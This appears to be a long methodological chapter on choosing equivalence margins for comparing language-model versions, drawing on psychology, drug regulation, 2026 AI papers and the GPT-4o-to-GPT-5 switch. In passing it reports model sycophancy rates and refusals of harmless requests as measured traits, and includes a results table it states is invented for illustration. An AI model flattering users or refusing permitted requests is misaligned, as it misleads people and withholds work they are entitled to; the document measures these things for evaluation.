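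The convention also does not specify which standard deviation to use. In the warmth example, the standard deviation is 1.2 for each version's scores and 0.9 for the differences between the two versions on each prompt. A margin of "0.2 standard deviations" could therefore mean 0.24 points or 0.18. Both choices are in common use. Cohen's *d*av divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the scores, and Cohen's *d*z divides it by the standard deviation of the paired differences.

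Either kind of margin changes with the test set. If the analyst added tax questions to the requests for personal advice, the spread of the scores might grow from 1.2 to 1.6 points, and the margin would grow from 0.24 to 0.32 points even though nobody had become less sensitive to a cold reply. This is why Riesthuis and Cribbie recommend setting thresholds in raw units, such as points on the scale or extra refusals per hundred requests, which do not depend on the spread and are easier to interpret.

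Raw units have their own drawback, because half a point means more on a 5-point scale than on a 7-point one. Anvari and Lakens suggest also reporting the percentage of the maximum possible score, calculated as

(score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) × 100

A difference of 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 0.15/6, or 2.5% of the scale's range. Expressing margins this way makes them comparable across scales without using the standard deviation, but it does not establish why 2.5% would be negligible.

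### Measurement noise

Another common argument is that a difference is negligible if it is smaller than the noise in the measurement. Medical researchers have worked this out in detail for questionnaires on which patients report their own symptoms. They start from the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in a single score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

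Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If a judge model's warmth ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of measurement is about 0.54 points. The difference between two scores contains error from both, so the analyst multiplies by √2 to get 0.76, then by 1.96 to get 1.5. A change of less than 1.5 points in the rating of one answer could easily be noise.

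This figure is far too wide a margin for comparing two versions. Errors in individual ratings largely cancel out when averaged over 400 prompts, and the standard error of that average was only 0.045 points. With a margin of 1.5, a version that had gone from friendly to curt could still be declared equivalent.

*Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* (Peipert, Cella and Hays, 2024) quotes draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on thresholds calculated from the spread or reliability of scores. According to the FDA, these distribution-based methods "do not directly consider the patient voice", so they can help show only how much a measurement varies and cannot be the sole basis for a threshold. The same objection applies to conventional effect sizes, because a standard deviation describes a group of patients and a questionnaire, and would be the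 same whether or not any patient cared about the change.

Peipert and colleagues argue that noise still matters when a doctor has to decide whether one patient has improved. In their view, the threshold should never be smaller than a change that chance alone could easily produce, because otherwise the doctor will count patients as changed when they are not. How strict to be depends on the questionnaire's reliability and on how much a false alarm matters.

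Raising the threshold in this way makes it harder to claim that a patient has changed, but in an equivalence test it would make it easier to claim that two model versions are alike. A developer would get a wider margin by using a worse judge model. Terwee and colleagues, whom Peipert and colleagues cite, gave a better solution for thresholds smaller than the noise, which is to use a more reliable questionnaire. For model versions, the analyst can also collect more answers.

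### People's own reports of change

Anchor-based methods find out which change in a score goes with a change that people themselves report. Anvari and Lakens adapted a version from medicine and tried it on the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a mood questionnaire on which people rate ten positive and ten negative emotions from 1 to 5. The procedure has five steps:

1. People fill in the questionnaire.
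2. A few days later, they fill it in again and answer an anchor question, which asks whether they feel much less positive than the first time, a little less, the same, a little more or much more. A separate question covers negative feelings.
3. The researcher subtracts each person's first score from their second.
4. The researcher groups people by their answer to the anchor question and averages the change in each group.
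5. The researcher subtracts the average change among people who felt "the same" from the average among those who felt "a little" different.

The last step mattered in this study of 775 Dutch students and British online participants because people who said they felt the same scored 0.18 points lower on positive feelings the second time, and slightly lower on negative ones. Scores often fall when people repeat a questionnaire. Relative to this group, positive scores rose by 0.26 points among people who felt a little more positive and fell by 0.39 among those who felt a little less positive. Negative scores rose by 0.33 among people who felt a little more negative and fell by 0.21 among those who felt a little less negative. These differences are 5% to 10% of the scale.

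The figures are not symmetric, so a margin may need upper and lower bounds of different sizes. For positive feelings, the study's figures would give bounds of about −0.39 and 0.26. Anvari and Lakens advise against adopting their figures in other settings and recommend repeating the procedure with the new study's measure and population.

#### Problems with the anchor

The method relies on people remembering how they felt. If they compared the two days accurately, their answers to the anchor question would correlate equally strongly with both scores, negatively with the first and positively with the second. For positive feelings, the correlation was 0.37 with the second score and almost zero with the first. People seem to have judged the change mostly from their current mood. Their answers correlated better with the actual change, at 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 that some medical researchers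 require.

Shortening the gap between questionnaires did not obviously help. Anvari (2023), in *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, repeated the procedure with 903 people and a gap of only one day, and found a very similar pattern of correlations. Anvari also varied whether people answered the anchor question before or after the second questionnaire. The order made little difference for positive feelings. Among people who felt a little more negative, the average change was 0.41 points with the anchor question first and 0.26 with it last, but the group was too small to show whether the order was responsible. Anvari warns against using these estimates as thresholds elsewhere.

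Calling the result the "smallest" difference that people experience is also misleading, because it is the average change among everyone who noticed a little, and many of them noticed a smaller one. If two model versions differed by exactly this amount, plenty of users would notice, so a margin for equivalence should be lower. *The challenges inherent with anchor-based approaches to the interpretation of important change* (Wyrwich and Norman, 2022) notes that the method also uses group averages to set a threshold for change within one person. An average shift below the threshold can still include individual changes well above it.

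#### Comparing things side by side

Memory is less of a problem if people can see both items at once. They rate each item and compare the items in pairs, and the researcher finds the difference in ratings that corresponds to "a little" better or worse. This design suits model versions better than the mood study's design does, because the two versions' answers to a prompt can appear side by side.

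Brühlmann (2023), in *Is a Mean Difference of 0.46 Relevant?*, used it in an exploratory study of how attractive websites are to people. In the study, 249 people in the United States rated screenshots of four Australian news sites and four shopping sites on a scale from 1 to 7, then compared the sites within each category. For 9News and ABC, the two news sites with the most similar ratings, a slight preference corresponded to a rating difference of 0.40 points, compared with 0.52 for the two most similar shopping sites.

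Brühlmann got the 0.46 in the title by multiplying the difference, 6.58% of the maximum possible score, by 7 to convert it back to points. But a scale from 1 to 7 spans only six points, and 6.58% of six is 0.39, which roughly matches the original 0.40. That estimate also covers only the people who slightly preferred 9News. The same calculation for those who slightly preferred ABC gives 0.70.

The choice of websites mattered even more. The Sydney Morning Herald and the Herald Sun received very different ratings overall, and people who called the Herald Sun "a little less" attractive had rated it 1.22 points lower. People apparently meant a larger difference by "a little" when the sites were very different. Brühlmann therefore prefers estimates from similar sites, and warns that even these may be too high for comparing two versions of one site.

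Brühlmann rightly concludes that users will probably notice a difference above the threshold, but that a difference below it may still matter to them. A threshold that may be too high can therefore support the claim that a new version is noticeably different, but not the claim that two versions are alike.

### The cost of a wrong decision

A margin can also be based on the consequences of wrongly treating two versions as equivalent. Riesthuis and Cribbie give the example of a study on whether alcohol impairs eyewitness memory. The researchers might treat a difference of less than one correctly remembered detail as negligible because it would be too small to matter in a legal case. A lawyer could dispute that reason without knowing any statistics, because it concerns how the result is used.

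For model versions, the costs are sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day, a new version would save it $2,000 a day in computing, and each extra refusal costs it about $0.20 in customer support and lost business. The saving disappears at 10,000 extra refusals a day, which is a rise of one percentage point in the refusal rate. A non-inferiority margin of one point would protect the company from losing money. If it wanted to keep at least half the saving, the margin would be half a point.

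This calculation leaves out the users who receive the refusals. The hour of work a user loses never appears in the company's accounts, and a customer who calculates a margin from their own losses may arrive at a much smaller one. The harm from wrongly carrying over a safety evaluation is even harder to put in monetary terms.

Small effects need special care. Researchers often defend them by saying they add up over time or across a large population. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 papers that cited a well-known article making this case. Thirty-one used it to argue that some effect was important, and none of the 48 considered why the observed effect might not be.

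A small effect may not build up, for many reasons. People get used to things, resist attempts to influence them, and often return to their usual mood after a disturbance. If a model becomes slightly more flattering, the effect might build up over months of daily use, or users might learn to discount the flattery. Anvari and colleagues ask researchers to state which mechanisms they expect and why those would outweigh the opposing ones, so that others can check the argument. The same standard should apply to a developer who calls a difference negligible.

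### Expert consensus

When costs are hard to estimate and nobody has run an anchor study, an analyst can ask a group of experts. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials to help them choose a smallest meaningful effect, and most of them did so. The paper also proposes a consensus-based framework for other fields. Riesthuis and Cribbie consider consensus more feasible than an anchor study, but only one of the 60 thresholds in their review relied on it.

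Most experts can name a figure, but it is not necessarily right. They may fall back on the conventions of their field, and the result depends on who takes part. Engineers who maintain a model may not notice a change in tone that its regular users find obvious. A consensus is therefore more credible if the panel includes people the change would affect and publishes its reasons along with the number.

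### What drug regulators require

A regulator can set a binding margin so that people don't have to argue about it in each case. The best-known example is the rule for generic drugs. A manufacturer typically gives volunteers both the generic and the original, then measures the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%.

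The rule began as a limit of 20% in either direction. The FDA relied on a medical judgement that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood levels would not matter to patients. It first applied this limit with the old method that Schuirmann criticised, and later with the two one-sided tests. In 1992 it recommended analysing the logarithms of the measurements, which turns differences into ratios. The lower limit stayed at 80%, and the upper limit became 1/0.8, or 125%. These limits are symmetric as ratios, because if the generic delivers 80% as much drug as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic.

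Those limits combine a clinical judgement with a choice made partly for statistical convenience. Keeping the old upper limit of 120% and setting the lower limit at about 83% would also have been symmetric on the logarithmic scale.

Generics have to be much closer to the original than people sometimes think when they read the rule as allowing differences of 20% or more, because the whole interval must fit within the limits. If the interval extends by a factor of 1.1 on each side of the observed ratio, that ratio has to be between 88% and about 114%. Regulators also adjust the limits according to the risk. For drugs where a small change in dose can cause harm, the European Medicines Agency narrows them to about 90% to 111%.

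#### The withdrawn rule for biosimilars

Biosimilars are close copies of drugs made in living cells. Even the original drug varies from batch to batch, and this variation can be used to set a margin. In draft guidance from September 2017, the FDA recommended testing the most important laboratory measurements for equivalence, with a margin of 1.5 times the standard deviation across batches of the original.

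One argument for basing a margin on variation between batches of the original drug is that patients have already been exposed to that variation, unlike the error in a questionnaire. If every batch of the original is safe and effective, a copy that stays within the same range should be too. A similar argument could apply to the ordinary variation between one model's answers to the same prompt.

But a margin of 1.5 standard deviations applies to the average, and a shift in the average moves every batch. If batches follow a normal distribution, about 2% of the original's batches lie more than two standard deviations above its average. If a copy had the same spread but an average 1.5 standard deviations higher, about 31% of its batches would lie above that point, so patients would routinely receive batches that were rare before. The rule also gives the widest margins to copies of the least consistent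 originals.

The margin made the test practical. With ten batches of each product, a copy with the same average as the original would pass close to nine times in ten. The FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018, after commenters raised concerns about the number of batches developers would have to sample and about the statistical methods. A new draft in 2019 replaced the equivalence test with a check on whether enough of the copy's batches fall within a range based on the original's. The figure of 1.5 standard deviations therefore comes from an abandoned proposal and is not a regulatory standard, though the withdrawal does not show that the FDA considered it too generous.

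No regulator has set a comparable number for language models. The European Union's Code of Practice uses the phrase "negligible margin of error" but does not quantify it, leaving the choice to the developer.

### Margins in AI papers from 2026

AI researchers have mostly relied on the weaker kinds of reason. The table puts three margins from 2026 papers into common units.

| Paper | Margin | Share of the scale | In standard deviations | Point of comparison |
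|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* | 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5 | 6% | 0.28 | Half a standard deviation |
| *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* | 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 3% | About 0.2 | Disagreement between annotators |
| *NOLLI* | 10 percentage points of accuracy | 10% | 0.2 to 0.3 for most models | Width of the difficulty bands |

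The audio paper defends its margin of 0.25 points by noting that it is stricter than half a standard deviation of the listeners' ratings, which would be 0.44 points. But half a standard deviation is an arbitrary convention, and being stricter than it is not evidence that listeners would not care about a quarter of a point. The researchers could have found out from the eleven listeners who had already rated both models' results for 30 requests. Asking them whether one result was a little better would have provided an anchor.

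The translation paper compares coherent documents with ones that mix sentences from several translation systems. It justifies its margin of three points on the grounds that this equals about 0.2 standard deviations and is smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. The second reason is based on measurement noise in single ratings, but the study compared averages. With 5,920 ratings in each condition, it estimated the difference between the averages at 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 1.25, so it could measure differences well below three points.

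Readers could also tell the two kinds of document apart. When raters saw matched passages from each, they picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator in 87% of 102 pairs. The scores were equivalent within the margin, but this does not show that readers would find the documents alike.

The same paper shows that a margin set in raw units can still be loose. It allows a difference of 0.5 points on an automatic metric with a 25-point scale. One version of this metric passed even though the paper gives its effect size as *d* = −0.69, which must be in standard deviations because a raw difference of 0.69 would exceed the margin. The difference was therefore a small part of the scale but medium to large by Cohen's labels. This can happen when most scores fall in a narrow part of the scale, because even a small margin can then cover much of the range they use.

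*NOLLI*, which compares puzzles in English and Korean, fixed its ten-point margin in advance. The margin has the same width as the bands that define the benchmark's difficulty levels. For example, a puzzle type counts as easy if a reference model solves between 65% and 85% of its puzzles, which is ten points either side of 75%. This gives the margin some meaning, since a gap inside it is no larger than the tolerance the benchmark already accepts in its difficulty settings. But the benchmark also requires neighbouring levels to differ by at least ten points, so a language gap of nearly ten points could be almost as large as the step from one level to the next.

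*PRISM* had the least to go on, since a margin suggested by a reviewer is expert judgement with a panel of one.

### Too small to matter or too small to measure

People's reports and the consequences of a mistake can support the claim that a difference is too small to matter, because both connect the score to someone who would be affected. A number from an expert panel or a regulator can support the claim only as well as the reasons behind it do. The 80% limit for generics is credible because it began with a judgement about patients, while the figure of 0.2 standard deviations is not based on any such judgement, however many papers use it.

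A margin based on noise supports only the claim that a difference is too small to measure, and that claim stops holding when someone collects more data or finds a better instrument. The exception is variation that people already experience and accept, such as differences between batches of a drug. An analyst who bases a margin on such variation still has to show that people accept it, and that a lasting shift in the average would be no worse than occasional variation around the old average.

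Sometimes the smallest meaningful difference is smaller than the test can exclude. If an anchor study of warmth supported a margin of 0.10, the comparison on 400 prompts would be inconclusive, and widening the margin to 0.15 would only hide that. If the observed difference stayed at 0.06, about 1,400 prompts would be enough to bring the interval inside 0.10.

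## How large a change of character is meaningful

An analyst can estimate the cost of a rise in refusals, but has no similar way to estimate the cost of a fall of 0.15 points in warmth. The same problem affects most of what people mean when they say that a new version has lost the old one's character. Character here means stable dispositions that show across many different prompts: how warmly the model addresses people, how candid it is about unwelcome truths, how far it defers to someone who objects, and what it will refuse. A new habit of replying curtly to people who are upset is therefore a change of character, though a single curt reply is not.

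Dispositions such as warmth and candour have no natural unit. How much warmth one point represents depends on the scoring instructions and on the judge model, which may use the whole scale or only the upper half. Counting behaviour doesn't solve this, because the counts depend on the test cases. For example, the share of users' false statements that a version corrects, which could serve as a measure of candour, depends on how plausible those statements are.

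### How far versions have moved

One way around the problem is to compare answers directly instead of scoring each one. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave 500 English prompts to successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models. A judge model compared each answer with GPT-4o's and, for each of 40 traits, picked the one that showed more of the trait. The resulting score, called strength, is the share of prompts on which the judge picked the tested version minus the share on which it picked GPT-4o, so it runs from −1 to 1. A strength of 0.26 for friendliness could mean that the tested version seemed friendlier on 40% of prompts and GPT-4o on 14%, with no winner on the rest.

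For each trait, the researchers took the largest difference in strength between any two versions from the same company. Averaged over the 40 traits, this difference was 0.26 for three ChatGPT models, 0.13 for three Gemini models and 0.13 for four Claude models. The ChatGPT models changed most even though OpenAI released them closer together.

| Largest difference in strength | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
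|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Verbosity | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Complimenting the user's question | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 40 traits | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Gemini and Claude had identical averages but changed in very different ways. The Claude models differed most in formatting, while the Gemini models differed most in politeness, friendliness and compliments. Someone who valued a model's warmth would have had much more reason to complain about Gemini, so a margin for the average of all traits would be of little use to them.

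Strength alone also can't set a margin, because it measures how often the judge detects a difference, not how large the difference is. A version that was very slightly friendlier on every prompt could score 1. Some of the movement is also noise, since for a trait such as friendliness, the largest difference among three identical versions would typically be about 0.04 from sampling error alone.

Personality questionnaires give absolute scores, and repeating them shows how much those scores vary. In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models played 100 invented people and rated them from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) by filling in a questionnaire. When a model filled it in twice with no event in between, its trait scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model.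 When the invented person went through a life event such as a divorce or promotion and reflected on it, the scores moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points.

The retest figures are one measure of same-version variation and, like other measures of noise, can't show that a shift is too small to matter. A conventional margin can't show this either. Wang and colleagues take 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations as representative of the average change in people's personality after a major life event. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the usual effect of a marriage or a job loss would therefore count as no change. Such events may change people very little, or the margin may be too wide, and we can't tell which from the convention alone.

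A worse problem with questionnaires is that, in the same study, changes in their scores barely correlated with changes in what the personas chose to do in ten concrete situations (correlations of 0.003 to 0.105). Two versions could therefore score as equivalent on a Big Five questionnaire and still treat users quite differently. An analyst should instead measure character from how a version answers ordinary requests.

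### What could make a change matter

The most direct reason to call a change of character meaningful is that people who talk to the model notice it. If regular users can't detect a fall in warmth under good conditions, they can hardly complain that the model has become cold. But people may notice a change, such as the loss of bullet points, and not care.

A change can also matter without anyone noticing, if it affects users' decisions or harms them. If a new version agrees slightly more often with users who are wrong, each of them sees one pleasant conversation and has nothing to compare it with. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, gives the example of a user who complains of having no success at dating. GPT-4o mostly reassured the user, while GPT-5 suggested working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. The user might well act differently after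 one answer than after the other. To set a margin based on these effects, an analyst has to measure outcomes, such as the share of users who leave the conversation still believing something false.

The clearest evidence of users suffering comes from Replika, an app that offers AI companions. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role play, and companions that used to join in began to reply "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts in the users' online community before and after the update and found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. They attributed these reactions to users feeling they had lost their original companion, and expected a colder conversational style to have a similar effect. The update affected one kind of request, so an average over all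 topics could have stayed well inside an equivalence margin while these users were in distress.

A developer's published description of the character it intends is another basis for judging how large a change is meaningful. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to be less effusive than GPT-4o and more like "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence", and it cut sycophantic answers from 14.5% to under 6%. The change was an improvement by that description, but it was too large for the two versions to count as alike. Two versions can also be equivalent while both depart from the description. Most descriptions, like "less effusive", give a direction but no amount, whereas a rule that the model never claims to be human sets a clear limit.

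### Whether people would call it the same individual

Some users want to know whether the new version is still the same individual. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, studied how people answer this question about a human. They told 148 Americans about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident, and asked how far they agreed that the recipient is still Jim. Each person read one of five versions. On a scale from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement, the average was 2.3 when Jim's mind stayed the same and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both in the version where he lost his desires and in the one where he lost the memories of his own life, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

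In another of their studies, 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait, from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, other personality traits 51.8%, desires 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. Some of the moral traits also matter in a chat assistant, such as empathy for the suffering of others (64.3%) and politeness (56.4%).

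Strohminger and Nichols (2015) found a similar result in real illness. They surveyed 248 people, mostly partners of patients with one of three neurodegenerative diseases. Change in a patient's moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of whether the patient still seemed to be the same person (standardised coefficient 0.73). Memory loss had no measurable effect after controlling for other symptoms. The same people reported both the patient's traits and the loss of identity, which may have strengthened the link.

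The finding may carry over to models, because users, like the patients' partners, judge identity from the outside by how someone treats them. But *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which deals with AI copies of people's personalities, presents this as an untested hypothesis. Memory may matter more for machines. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026), workshop participants tied a robot's identity over time to its memory of earlier interactions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users feel a loss when an update disrupts several especially telling features at once, which need not be moral ones.

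Even if the finding carries over, it can only rank traits. Strohminger and Nichols asked about the removal of whole traits, so their results can't show how small a moral change has to be before people overlook it. The results give some support to setting tighter margins for moral dispositions than for style. According to Heiphetz (2018), people also think a change in someone's widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, would change that person more than a change in their controversial ones, such as those about abortion. If people judge models the same way, a new willingness to help with violence would seem like a larger change than a new position on a disputed question.

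Two model versions can be equivalent within a margin without being numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing, just as two copies of a book can match word for word and still be two books. Small differences can also add up, so each version in a series can be equivalent to the one before while the last is far from the first. This can't happen with identity, because if A is identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C. Some users care about numerical identity. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes one who had named their companion Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A successor that passed every equivalence test might not satisfy this person. Others may care mainly about the character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that the character's continuity may matter independently of whether the same underlying thing continues to bear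 it. Equivalence tests can address only this continuity of character.

### What happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. It restored GPT-4o within days, after users protested. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, so the percentages describe protesters rather than users in general.

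Part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the switch. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. Judging the size of a character change by the volume of protest would therefore partly measure resentment at having no choice.

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected a broader sample of 668,063 Reddit posts about AI models and compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and that of negative posts rose by 10.3. Many complaints were about the forced upgrade or worse results in writing and coding, so the shift doesn't measure reactions to character alone. Sentiment partly recovered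 with GPT-5.1, although the judge model used by Findeis and colleagues rated GPT-5.1 less friendly than GPT-5.

The same judge found GPT-5 friendlier than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.26) and more empathetic (0.15), while many users were calling it cold. The users may have been right, because the comparison used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated before launching GPT-5, and the prompts covered general topics instead of personal ones. OpenAI also promised after the launch to make GPT-5 warmer. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that users were about to get a warmer model.

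#### Noticing a difference and preferring one version

Surge AI ran a double-blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on topics such as sensitive life advice and venting, and saw answers from both models in each one. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI called this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but if the conversations are independent, the five-point gap has a z-score of only about 1.5 and a 90% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 10.4 points.

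A near-even split in preferences doesn't show that the models are alike, either. If half the evaluators like a gushing style and half dislike it, their preferences cancel out however different the models are. The evaluators found problems with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An equivalence test on the share of people who prefer each version would therefore test only whether the versions are equally popular.

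An anonymous creator built a website where people voted blind between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but people who choose to post their results are a poor sample. More usefully, the creator had told both models to give short answers without formatting because they were otherwise too easy to tell apart, so people could evidently notice a difference whichever version they preferred.

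### An anchor study for character

An anchor study could measure how large a shift in warmth must be for people to notice it. Nobody appears to have published one for successive versions of a chat model, so the design below is a proposal, and its results are invented to show the calculation.

The study needs a range of differences in warmth, but the two real versions differ by only one amount. The researchers therefore create several variants of the old version by instructing it to be less warm, to a different degree in each. They measure each variant's average warmth on a large set of prompts, using the same judge model and scale as the equivalence test. They should also include the real new version, because an instruction to be less warm may shorten the answers or change them in other ways.

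Readers then compare two sets of conversations without knowing where either came from. Single answers vary too much for this comparison. In the earlier warmth example, the difference between two versions' scores on one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, far larger than an average shift of 0.1. With ten conversations in each set, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 0.3 points. The readers' task also becomes more like that of a regular user, who forms an impression over many conversations.

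Some readers should compare two sets from the same version. Readers who expect a change may find one that isn't there, and without same-version pairs the researchers could not tell these false alarms from real detection. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, used a similar safeguard when they tested whether people notice a new face-recognition model behind a photo search. They assigned one of two models at random in each of eight trials, so the model did not always change between trials. People had difficulty noticing the updates.

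For each trait, the readers compare the second set with the first on a five-point scale, such as much colder, a little colder, the same, a little warmer or much warmer. A separate question asks whether both sets could have come from the same assistant. Its wording can follow Strohminger and Nichols, who asked participants whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. The question about preference comes last so that it doesn't influence the others. Half of the readers see the original formatting and half see plain text, which shows how much of the difference they notice comes from formatting.

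Suppose the study gives these results for a fall in warmth:

| Average fall in warmth (scale from 1 to 7) | Readers who say "colder" | Increase over same-version pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same version) | 20% | |
| 0.1 points | 23% | 3 points |
| 0.2 points | 31% | 11 points |
| 0.4 points | 52% | 32 points |
| 0.8 points | 81% | 61 points |

Most readers report a colder version once the fall reaches about 0.4 points. The margin has to be well below that, because at 0.4 points nearly a third more readers report a change than when nothing has changed. If the developer and its users agree to accept five more readers in 100 reporting a change, interpolating between the rows for 0.1 and 0.2 gives a margin of about 0.12 points. This estimate has sampling error, so a cautious analyst would use the lower end of its confidence interval.

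Reading other people's conversations still differs from talking to a familiar assistant for months. A longer study could give volunteers either the old version or the new one for two weeks, without saying which, then ask the same questions. It would cost more and need the volunteers' consent, but it would test the situation users complain about.

### Separate margins for each trait and direction

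Warmth, candour and refusals need separate margins because people notice these traits to different degrees and a change in each does a different kind of harm. The direction of the change also matters. The table gives examples of margins a developer might set for an assistant used for personal advice.

| Measure | Main reason a change matters | Largest fall allowed | Largest rise allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
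| Warmth on personal topics, from 1 to 7 | Users notice | 0.12 points | 0.25 points |
| Share of users' false statements that the model corrects | Users act on false beliefs | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Share of correct answers it abandons when a user objects | Users act on wrong answers | 5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Share of harmless requests it refuses | Users lose time | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
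| Share of dangerous requests it refuses | Other people may come to harm | 0.5 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

In the paired comparison on 400 prompts, the new version was 0.06 points warmer, with a 90% interval from −0.01 to 0.13. It passes with the asymmetric bounds of −0.12 and 0.25 but would narrowly fail with bounds of ±0.12. The analyst therefore needs to fix both bounds, and the reasons for them, before seeing whether the new version is warmer or cooler. If a separate measure shows that warmer versions also flatter people more, there is a case for making the upper bound tighter than the lower one.

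The table limits improvements as well as declines because a claim that the character is the same needs both limits. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes research in which moral changes for the better and for the worse both disrupted people's sense of someone's identity more than memory loss did. Similarly, a model that suddenly began to correct every small error might be more truthful but seem like a different character. A developer who only wants to show that candour has not got worse can drop the upper limit and run a non-inferiority test.

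### Objections to a character margin

A threshold set for the average reader may suit few users. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal and found language of attachment in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. The sample is small, and one person coded it with the help of a language model, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously. An overall rate can also hide a sensitive minority. If 5% of readers always detected a fall of 0.1 points and the rest never did, the share saying "colder" would rise only from 20% to 24%, within the agreed tolerance. The study should therefore report results for groups chosen in advance, such as daily users and people who use the model for emotional support. A claim that covers all users should use the margin of the most sensitive group; otherwise, the developer should state which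 users it covers.

Attachment may also colour people's reports, and users who resent losing a model may report coldness that isn't there. Blind comparison hides the version's name, and the same-version pairs help to separate suspicion from perception. If attached users say "colder" for 45% of same-version pairs and 46% of pairs with a real fall of 0.1 points, their reports mostly reflect suspicion. If their figures are 20% and 40%, they are better at spotting the change than other people, and the developer has no good reason to discount their reports. Reports coloured by attachment may still describe real distress, as they did at Replika, but that distress is evidence about the harm of replacing a model, not about how much its behaviour has changed.

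Rare behaviour poses a more serious difficulty, because it can matter more than the average. Suppose the new version turns contemptuous in one conversation in 1,000, where its warmth falls from 6 to 1. Average warmth falls by only 0.005 points, which is within any sensible margin. At a million conversations a day, 1,000 people a day would encounter the contempt, and some of them might remember it as the model's true character. No margin for the average can deal with this, so the analyst has to count such episodes separately and limit how often they may occur, based on the harm they do.

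Any cut-off on a continuum is partly a decision. The 0.12-point margin came from an agreement to accept five extra reports in 100, not from an abrupt change in readers' responses at that point. An anchor study can show how many people will notice a given shift, but people still have to decide how many are too many. That is a reason to publish the whole table of results along with the chosen margin. A user who would accept only one extra report in 100 could then work out a margin of about 0.03 points and check whether the new version meets it.

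## How many prompts and samples are needed

If warmth scores vary as much as in the earlier comparison and the two versions really are equally warm on average, testing a margin of 0.15 points requires about 310 prompts, and testing a margin of 0.03 points requires about 7,700. This calculation is best done before collecting any answers.

### Power and sample size

The power of an equivalence test is the probability that it declares equivalence when the true difference has a stated value inside the margin. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means that the test will fail to declare equivalence in one in five comparisons of versions that differ by that value.

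Two versions pass when the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of the margin. In large samples, observed differences follow a roughly normal distribution around the true difference, δ, so

power = Φ((*m* − δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((*m* + δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the true difference is zero, this becomes 2Φ(*m*/SE − 1.645) − 1. A negative result means that the power is zero.

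The warmth comparison had 400 prompts, a standard error of 0.045 and a margin of 0.15. Its power was about 91% if the versions were equally warm, 64% if they differed by 0.06 and 30% if they differed by 0.10. With fewer than 98 prompts, the 90% interval would have been wider than the range from −0.15 to 0.15, so the versions could not have passed whatever the observed difference.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts, *n*. Solving for *n* gives

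*n* = ((1.645 + *z*) × SD / (*m* − |δ|))²

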